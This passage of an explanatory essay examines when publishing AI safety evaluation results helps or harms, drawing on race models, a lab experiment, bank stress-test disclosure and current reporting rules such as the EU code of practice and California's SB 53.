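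The danger is greater if a loser can also cause a disaster. In the main example, suppose that neither state knows its capability, the better performer always wins, and the two states' precautions count equally towards overall safety. Each state then chooses a safety of 44 percent instead of 80, because it alone bears the burden of its precautions but shares the benefit. This version may describe AI better than the original, since a model can do damage during internal testing even if its developer doesn't end up ahead.

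### Satellites and missiles

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with races from the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, which showed the United States publicly that it was slightly behind. The US government then prioritised its delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

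Secrecy made the missile race worse. Soviet leaders boasted about long-range missiles they didn't have, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. By 1961 the United States had built 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only four. An accurate public count might have calmed the Americans earlier. But the United States built most of its missiles after it knew it was ahead, reaching more than 1,000 by 1965, so the model explains the start of the race better than its continuation.

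### Races that last for years

Unlike firms in a race with a single finish, the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) can respond to each other's past choices, because they can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends all their profits. They can avoid this risk by pacing, which means developing no faster than safety research allows. Each firm paces because it expects its rival to start racing if it doesn't.

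This threat works only if the rival notices the racing in time. Suppose a firm that develops at full speed raises its own profits at a rate of 50 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 40 percent. Safety research moves half as fast, firms discount future profits at 20 percent a year, and the risk of disaster is 10 percent a year whenever the leader is ahead of safety research. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, pacing forever is worth 6.7 years of current profits. Racing is worth 5 years of current profits, plus one more for each year the rival fails to notice. Pacing therefore lasts only if rivals can see each other's progress within about 20 months. If the risk of disaster is 6 percent a year, they have to see it within four months.

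Developers normally first see a rival's model when it is released, so publishing capability results before then lets them learn about it sooner. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators embedded in the companies could do the same. Transparency makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing by both firms remains an equilibrium however quickly they learn about each other. In the example, if the risk of disaster were below 5 percent a year, firms would race even with almost no delay in learning about each other.

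An earlier model gives a more mixed result. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers firms that can stop developing for good but may take time to notice that a rival has stopped. If noticing takes too long, both may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops first loses ground in the meantime. Faster detection helps, but it also means that a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. When firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, a small improvement in transparency can therefore prevent them from stopping early, while a larger one can make early stopping possible again. These results concern news that a rival has stopped, not news of how capable its AI model is.

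### Warnings that rivals can read

A developer may want to warn the public about a danger without revealing its progress to rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found a dangerous capability and can publish proof of it. The warning lets defenders prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software. The warning contains no performance scores, but advanced projects are more likely to produce dangerous findings, so a rival can infer that the laboratory may be ahead. The rival then decides whether to bring forward its next big investment.

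In Ding's numerical example, 20 percent of projects produce a dangerous finding. Of these projects, 70 percent are advanced, compared with 10 percent of the others. The rival gains 10 by accelerating if the laboratory is advanced and nothing if it isn't. It loses 3 either way, and another 3 if the danger is real, because it could suffer from an accident too. If it knows the danger is real, it accelerates only if it thinks there is at least a 60 percent chance that the laboratory is advanced. Before it sees any warning, it puts that chance at 22 percent.

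If the rival accelerates, an advanced laboratory loses 3 because it has a valuable lead to protect, while a less advanced one loses only 1. An advanced laboratory may therefore stay silent about a danger that a less advanced one would report, even if both have the same evidence and publishing costs. The rival takes this into account. Suppose a laboratory's private return from a warning, before subtracting any costs, is 4. If the rival accelerated after every warning, only 44 percent of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would do better not to accelerate. If it never accelerated, 70 percent would, and it would do better to accelerate. In equilibrium, it accelerates after 61 percent of warnings, which keeps the share from advanced laboratories at exactly 60 percent, where the rival does equally well either way.

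A warning reduces the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, but a rival that accelerates after the warning raises it by 4 points. The table shows the net effect on a baseline accident risk of 3.6 percent. The percentages of laboratories in the table are calculated only among those that have found a danger.

| Private return from a warning | Advanced laboratories that warn | Others that warn | Warnings after which the rival accelerates | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
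|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3.4% | 5.3% | 11% | −0.0202 |
| 2.475 | 11.3% | 17.5% | 38% | −0.0394 |
| 4 | 18.2% | 28.3% | 61% | −0.0244 |
| 7 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 100% | +0.0767 |

A laboratory's private return from issuing a warning includes 0.75 from the lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. The rest is an outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity. A modest reward leads laboratories to issue warnings they would otherwise have withheld, but a large one makes the rival accelerate so often that warnings do more harm than good. An official who looked only at the warnings would miss this change, because the share that comes from advanced laboratories rises only from 60 to 61 percent when the private return rises from 4 to 7.

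Ding proves that voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident if the laboratory gets no outside reward. The laboratory pays to verify its findings and may lose part of its lead, and its only benefit is a lower chance of an accident. It therefore issues a warning only if it expects the defenders' response to lower the risk by more than the rival's response raises it. The proof fails if a warning protects the laboratory's own customers while the rival's acceleration endangers other people. It also fails if warnings are good advertising, which is roughly what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was complaining about when he called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing".

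Pre-deployment evaluations differ from these warnings when someone other than the laboratory decides whether to publish. If a regulator published every dangerous finding, laboratories could not withhold any, so 70 percent of the published findings would come from advanced projects and the rival would accelerate after each one. In the example, this would raise accident risk by 0.2 percentage points. The risk would fall by 0.6 percentage points if the regulator sent the same findings only to defenders and the rival learned nothing.

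Ding also lets laboratories choose between a public warning and a confidential report. The confidential report reaches fewer defenders and reduces accident risk by 2 points, compared with 3 for a public warning. If the private return is 4 from a public warning and 3.75 from a confidential report, adding the confidential channel increases the total reduction in accident risk from 0.0244 to 0.1593 percentage points. A confidential channel alone would reduce the risk by 0.125 points, less than the two together. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report a danger do so confidentially. The rival accelerates after only 8 percent of public warnings, because if it accelerated more often, every advanced laboratory would switch to the confidential channel and public warnings would no longer be a sign of progress. These results assume that confidential reports never leak.

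The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real companies. The model also assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the lead were too large, news of it would discourage the rival, as it does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model when states are far apart.

### Falling behind in an experiment

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired online participants as rival companies in a simple race. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending it. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, and tied players shared it.

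Unsafe choices increased the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a player in the 90 percent group who chose unsafe development in a third of the rounds faced a 30 percent chance of a setback if they won.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a separate measure of their attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The findings about competition come from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

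The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. For players in an average position who had just chosen safety, this multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safety, each extra step behind raised the odds by about a third in one of the two full analyses (p = 0.048). In the other, which left out players' first-round choices, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe choice while their opponent chose safety, the estimated effect was reversed, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose unsafe development again.

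Players could always see both positions and their opponent's last move, so the experiment can't show whether hiding this information would have made them more careful. But it suggests that developers may respond more strongly to seeing a rival cut corners than to seeing a rival ahead. If so, publishing evidence that rivals are being careful could help slow a race.

### The case for publishing anyway

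In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had helped set up one of the first groups to test models for dangerous abilities, argued that evaluators should share much more of what they learn. He thought better public understanding of what AI can do might reduce the risk from it by tens of percent. He reasoned that developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions, and that governments are unlikely to act without evidence of danger. He accepted that publishing would also speed up AI development somewhat, but guessed that the benefits were five to ten times larger than the harm from this faster development.

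One of his reasons was that the people pushing hardest for faster progress already know what AI models can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders, such as officials and researchers in other fields. In the race models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, by contrast, the only audience is the competitors. These models include no government that could act on the results and no users who could protect themselves, so publicity can only affect how hard the competitors race. Ding's model does include defenders, and in it a voluntary warning that earns no reward does more good than harm.

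But the argument that insiders already know applies better to released models than to unreleased ones, because any developer can buy access to a rival's released model and test it. Competitors had no such access to Mythos Preview before Anthropic's announcement in April 2026. The companies most able to respond to a pre-deployment result can therefore learn something new from it.

Christiano also argued that faster progress now would slow progress later, because developers would use up the easiest improvements sooner. He guessed that speeding up work on AI agents by one day would delay later progress by about half a day, and that a day of preparation would be about twice as useful once AI systems were very powerful. If both guesses are right, the half day gained later makes up for the day lost now. This argument is weaker in late 2026, because AI is already powerful enough for days of preparation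 to be valuable and there may be less time left to regain them.

Impressive results can also attract investment, which has an uncertain effect on safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe once a firm builds AGI, depending on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Above that size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI would leave them worse off on average.

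### What real developers have done

By its own account, which Ding cites, OpenAI started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that somebody else had made a breakthrough. This shows that a leading developer can redirect its staff and computers at short notice. But the rumours concerned mathematics, not the results of a safety evaluation, and nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI took less care because of them.

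The response to Mythos Preview is harder to interpret. Shortly after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives security specialists access to its models. The programme had been running since February, and Ding concludes that public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Giving defenders more access is also different from building a more dangerous model sooner. Even if OpenAI was responding to the announcement, outsiders can't tell whether it was responding to the benchmark results or the warning in it.

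Developers also release models very close together. In September 2026, the Chinese trade press article *模型发布当天就过时* (钛媒体) reported three launches in two days, with one model overtaken after five hours. Nobody can train a frontier model in five hours, so the later developer must have had its model nearly ready. It may have brought the launch forward and shortened its final tests, or both companies may have kept to their plans.

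To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know what a company had planned before it saw its rival's results. Ding recommends comparing the dates of the company's actions with its earlier schedules for computing and deployment, and separating attempts to build stronger models from efforts to give defenders wider access. The company's safety-testing plans would matter too, because it can launch early without skipping tests by finishing them sooner.

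## Changing who learns the results, and when

In most of the examples so far, people were harmed because of what others learned from a test. An evaluator can prevent this by making the test less accurate, or by running the best test available and changing who sees the results, how much detail they see, or when they see them. For example, if an evaluator tells only a program's maker about a flaw until a fix is ready, a more accurate test doesn't help attackers.

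Bank regulators have long faced this choice, because they know better than investors which banks might fail in a recession. US regulators share their ordinary bank ratings, known as CAMELS, only with each bank's top management, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Should regulators reveal information about banks* (2014). But in 2009, during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve estimated how 19 large banks would fare in a severe downturn, which is called a stress test, and published the results for each bank.

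### Grading the banks

*Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2013) models a regulator that knows how strong each bank is and decides what to tell investors. A bank owns an asset of uncertain value and gets a bonus if it ends up with enough cash. The bonus could stand for a profitable project or for avoiding a run by depositors. The bank can sell the asset to investors before anyone knows its final value. The sale works like insurance because the bank swaps an uncertain sum for a certain one, but it protects the bonus only if the price is high enough.

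*Stress tests and information disclosure* (Cox, Davis and colleagues, 2023) gives a numerical example of the model. There are three equally common types of bank, whose assets are worth 6, 9 and 13 on average. Chance then raises or lowers the value of each bank's assets by up to 5. A bank whose assets end up worth at least 10 gets a bonus of 15.

If the regulator publishes nothing, investors will pay at most 9.33, the average value. Banks that don't know their own strength refuse to sell, because a sale at that price would rule out the bonus. If they know it, only the weakest want to sell, so investors offer just 6. Either way, every bank can get the bonus only by luck. If the regulator publishes exact results, the strongest banks can sell for 13 and secure the bonus, but the other two kinds still can't.

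The regulator does better by putting the middle and strongest banks in one grade and the weakest in another. Investors will pay 11 for an asset from any bank in the upper grade, so the middle and strongest banks both get the bonus. The table shows how often each kind of bank gets it.

| What the regulator publishes | Weakest banks | Middle banks | Strongest banks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
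| Nothing | 10% | 40% | 80% | 43% |
| Exact results | 10% | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| Two grades | 10% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Two grades, with half of the weakest banks promoted | 55% | 100% | 100% | 85% |

The last row applies Goldstein and Leitner's formulas to the same banks. Since investors pay 11 for the upper grade and banks need only 10, the regulator can also give that grade to half of the weakest banks, chosen at random. Investors know the rule and pay the average value of the banks in the grade, so they aren't cheated.

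Publishing no results works better in good times. If the weakest banks' assets were worth 8 instead of 6, the average would be 10, and with no published results every bank could sell its assets and secure its bonus. Publishing exact results would cut the share of banks that get the bonus from 100 to 57 percent, which is the Hirshleifer effect. In the Smith School of Business' *Stress tests when is full disclosure too much information*, the economist Pierre Chaigneau also recommends withholding individual banks' results in good times. In bad times he would identify the good and bad banks instead of grouping them, because his model is about preventing runs.

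A grade gives investors less information than the exact result, just as a less accurate test would. But the regulator still has the exact result and can order the weakest banks to raise more capital.

The regulator's actions can also reveal the results. In another of Goldstein and Leitner's examples, one bank is worth 1.2 and another 0.4, each needs to raise 1 by selling shares, and the regulator has 0.4 to spend. If the weak bank gets all the money, investors can tell it is weak and value it at only 0.8. If the regulator splits the money equally, the banks are worth 1.4 and 0.6. Investors who can't tell them apart will pay 1 for either, so both survive. The US government did something similar in the financial crisis when it put capital into nine large institutions. Ben Bernanke, then head of the Federal Reserve, later told investigators that the government wanted to avoid marking any one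 bank as weak. An AI institute that offered emergency security help only to developers whose models failed a test would reveal who had failed.

Broad grades could also make AI risks easier to insure. Suppose an insurer won't cover hospitals if it estimates their risk of a costly break-in at more than 3 percent a year, and hospitals using three different AI models face risks of 1, 4 and 10 percent. If the insurer has no test results, it goes by the average of 5 percent and covers nobody. If it has exact results, it covers only users of the safest model. If an evaluator gives the first two models the same grade, their average risk is 2.5 percent, and users of both can buy insurance.

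But the grade would also hide a difference that hospitals could act on. With exact results, a hospital using the second model could switch to the first and become both safer and insurable. Investors in the bank model can't all switch, because somebody has to own the weak banks' assets. Broad grades are therefore most useful where customers can't switch and developers can't quickly fix the problem.

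### What happened when regulators published

*Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2015) studied nine announcements of US results between 2009 and 2015 and found that investors learned something from them. In the three days around an announcement, tested banks' share returns differed from what market conditions would predict by an average of 2.75 percentage points, up or down, compared with about 1.5 at ordinary times. The shares of large banks that the Federal Reserve hadn't tested also moved more than usual. These findings fit the ECB's argument that published results help investors tell banks apart.

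The researchers also looked for the Hirshleifer effect in short-term lending between banks, which helps banks that run short of cash. They found no sign that testing had reduced this lending. Banks with poor results didn't borrow significantly less than others, or pay more to borrow.

Banks held so much spare cash after 2008 that they had little need to borrow from one another. The study may have found no damage because there was little risk-sharing between them to lose. Flannery and colleagues warn that most of the announcements came in calm years, but this is a smaller problem, because they cite an argument from Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed*, that publication should harm this kind of risk-sharing most in normal times.

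*The dark side of stress tests* (2018) presents a model in which publishing test results lowers expected risk-adjusted profits for a sizeable minority of banks, especially those most important to the financial system. Data from the 2011 and 2014 tests support this. But a fall in some banks' profits doesn't necessarily mean a loss for society.

Publication can also change what banks do before the test. In a model by Moreno and Takalo (2024), banks that know their results will be public choose risky assets in the hope of a good result. In the model, a more precise test does harm in competitive markets by leading banks to take more risk. Flannery and colleagues found little evidence that real banks had moved their lending towards loans the Federal Reserve rated as safer, but they couldn't see whether banks had made riskier loans within each category.

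Cox and colleagues tested the three-bank example with 153 students, who played banks or investors. The investors regularly paid too much, which made the differences between the publication rules less clear. In a second version, a computer played the investors and always offered the expected value. The two-grade rule then increased risk-sharing largely as predicted, even though many students sold when they should have held on, or the reverse. Only 29 students took part in that version, so it supports the theory but doesn't prove much about real banks.

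Regulators also have to decide how much to reveal about the test itself. The Federal Reserve has kept its models secret so that banks can't tailor their business to them. But Leitner and Williams (2023) point out that a bank may turn down a good investment if it can't predict how the investment will affect its test results.

On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve voted 6 to 1 to seek public comment every year on its stress test scenarios and models (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Michael Barr, who cast the only opposing vote, warned that the changes would seriously weaken the test (凤凰网, 2026, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). AI evaluators face the same dilemma, because developers can train their models for any test whose questions they know.

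From 2028 the Federal Reserve will also base a bank's capital requirement on the average of its last two results. It expects the changes to cut year-to-year swings in the requirement by about half. Averaging alone would halve the swings if each year's result were independent, because the average changes by only half the difference between the newest result and the one that drops out. Averaging makes the consequences of a test steadier without reducing the test's accuracy. But it would be a poor way to report dangerous AI capabilities, because a dangerous model could look only half as dangerous as it is if the previous model was harmless.

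### Who learns what about a new AI model

Governments and developers already give different audiences different information about AI models, mainly to protect security and trade secrets. The table summarises the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who learns first | What they learn | What the public learns, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by US and UK institutes | The institute and the developer | Detailed results for selected dangers | Some results, often after release |
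| EU rules | The developer, then the EU's AI Office | A full safety report, and reports of serious incidents | At most a summary of the safety report |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, then a state emergency office | Risks from internal use, and serious incidents | A summary of risk assessments by release, and yearly incident figures from 2027 |
| System cards | The developer | All the results of its own tests | The results it chooses or has to publish, usually on release day |
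| Warnings to defenders | Makers of the affected software | Technical details of each flaw | The details, after a fix or a deadline |

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a US government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The institute worked with UK AISI on its first tests, and they published joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The developers could use the findings before release, but customers had to wait for the reports, which came out about four weeks after the Claude model and two weeks after o1.

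In the European Union, the regulator gets more information than the public does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice that requires them to send the AI Office a detailed safety report by the time a model goes on the market, or up to 15 working days later in some cases. They must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Officials must protect trade secrets, and developers publish a summary of the safety report only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. Because the full report can arrive on release day, it is more useful to officials for supervising a model than for deciding whether it should be released.

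California's SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. But by the time they release a new model, developers have to publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them.

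From 2027 the office will also publish yearly incident figures without naming the companies. This is one of the few arrangements that could let everyone learn how great the danger is without revealing who will gain or lose from it. But there are so few frontier developers that readers may be able to guess which company an incident involved.

Customers, insurers and rivals all get access to a system card at the same time, on the day the model is released. Rivals learn little from it that they couldn't learn by testing the model themselves. But a developer that renews its insurance just before a release knows more about its risk than the insurer does. The insurer could reduce this advantage by asking to see the results in confidence before renewal.

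Warning defenders before the public separates audiences most sharply. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing applied the same idea to thousands of flaws at once. A confidential channel can also be used alongside public warnings, and in Ding's model the two together reduced accidents more than either did alone.

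### What secrecy costs

Confidential results are hard to check, as Schneier complained about Mythos Preview, and a developer with something to hide could cite security as a reason to withhold them. Ezell and Bucknall propose ways to reduce this problem, including having outsiders assess the risks, limiting what companies can keep confidential, and protecting employees who report dangers.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that officials shouldn't accept a company's case for secrecy without scrutiny. They write about algorithms that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. Companies often say that publishing details would help applicants cheat or competitors copy the algorithm. Cofone and Strandburg would have companies first disclose information that does neither, such as how often the algorithm makes mistakes and about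 whom. If that information showed a suspicious pattern, the company would have to explain it and reveal more. Similarly, an AI developer could publish how often its model succeeded at a dangerous task, and how hard the testers had tried to make it succeed, without publishing the task.

Secrets also become harder to keep as more people learn them. If each organisation that receives a warning has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 5 percent with five organisations and 87 percent with 200. Project Glasswing had invited nearly 200 organisations by June 2026. A leak can be worse than publication, because attackers may learn of a flaw while most defenders still don't know about it. Even without a leak, insiders can trade on what they know.

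People who don't get a warning can't protect themselves. Suppose 100 hospitals use software with a flaw that nobody can fix yet. A public warning would let half of them switch off the affected feature, but it would also give attackers a 30 percent chance of working out how to exploit the flaw. On average, 15 of the 50 hospitals still exposed would then suffer a break-in. Without a warning, all 100 remain exposed, so secrecy is better only if attackers have less than a 15 percent chance of finding the flaw by themselves. That chance rises as similar AI models spread, so publishing may become the better choice within six months.

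Ui (2022), in *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information*, gives another reason to publish. People who get less public information may spend more on finding things out for themselves. Ui studies officials who don't know how much this private research costs and want to make the worst case as good as possible. In one example, where firms compete by choosing how much to produce, these officials would do best to publish everything, even if they might do best to publish nothing when they knew the costs. AI institutes are closer to the position of officials who don't know the costs, since they can't easily tell how much customers, insurers and rivals spend on their own tests.

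### Promising not to look, or not to tell

A and B could still insure each other if the developer of their AI model promised not to test it until they had signed. But they would have no good way to check that the developer had kept its promise, because a company can test a model without leaving any sign outsiders can see, and its staff learn a lot about a model just by using it. The promise would also be dangerous, because the developer would give up its chance to fix serious flaws before release. And EU rules require developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them anyway.

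A developer may also avoid testing because a bad result could later help someone sue it. Ezell and Bucknall's proposals include changing liability rules and expanding legal privileges. These changes could encourage testing if they kept a developer from being worse off in court for having tested, but they could also help it hide the results.

Those with bad results have the least reason to break an agreement to keep results secret. Suppose five developers with scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 agree to keep their scores secret. Customers know the five scores but not who got which, so they treat every model as if it scored 70. The developers with 80 and 90 would gain by publishing. Once they do, the average of the other three is 60, so the developer with 70 publishes too, and then the one with 60 does. Everybody can then infer that the last developer scored 50. The strongest bank in the earlier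 example has the same incentive to disclose, because it could sell its asset for 13 instead of 11 if it proved how strong it was.

A contract with penalties could stop this, but an agreement among rivals to hide the quality of their products might break competition law. A law against publishing accurate safety results would also be hard to defend, because customers could no longer choose safer models.

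A regulator that promises to publish only broad grades may still be tempted to give the upper grade to too many weak banks, as Goldstein and Leitner point out, and investors who expect this will pay less for that grade. But if there are many banks, the regulator has no reason to change its grading rule after seeing the results, because the mix of strong and weak banks is what it expected. An AI institute that tests only a few frontier developers could get an unexpected mix and be tempted to move the boundary between grades.

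A more promising method is for an outside tester to keep the results secret until A and B have signed. The tester could publish a cryptographic hash of the full results at the start, as Anthropic did for the flaws that Mythos Preview found. The hash wouldn't prove that the tester had included every test, so the tester would also have to publish a list of the tests before running them.

Dangerous findings would need an exception, so that the developer and defenders could act at once. Even if the tester made these findings public, A and B would keep most of their insurance. Suppose a fifth of strong models have a dangerous capability and no weak ones do, and the tester announces only such dangers before the companies sign. The companies would then know from a warning that the model is strong, and if there is no warning, the chance that it is strong falls from 50 to 44 percent. The certainty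 equivalent falls by about 1 for A and 2 for B, compared with 13.4 for each if the tester published a perfect result.

The seal is most likely to fail through the developer, whose staff have usually been using a model for some time before an outsider can test it. Either company might learn from them what the seal is meant to hide, so A and B are safer if they sign before the model exists.
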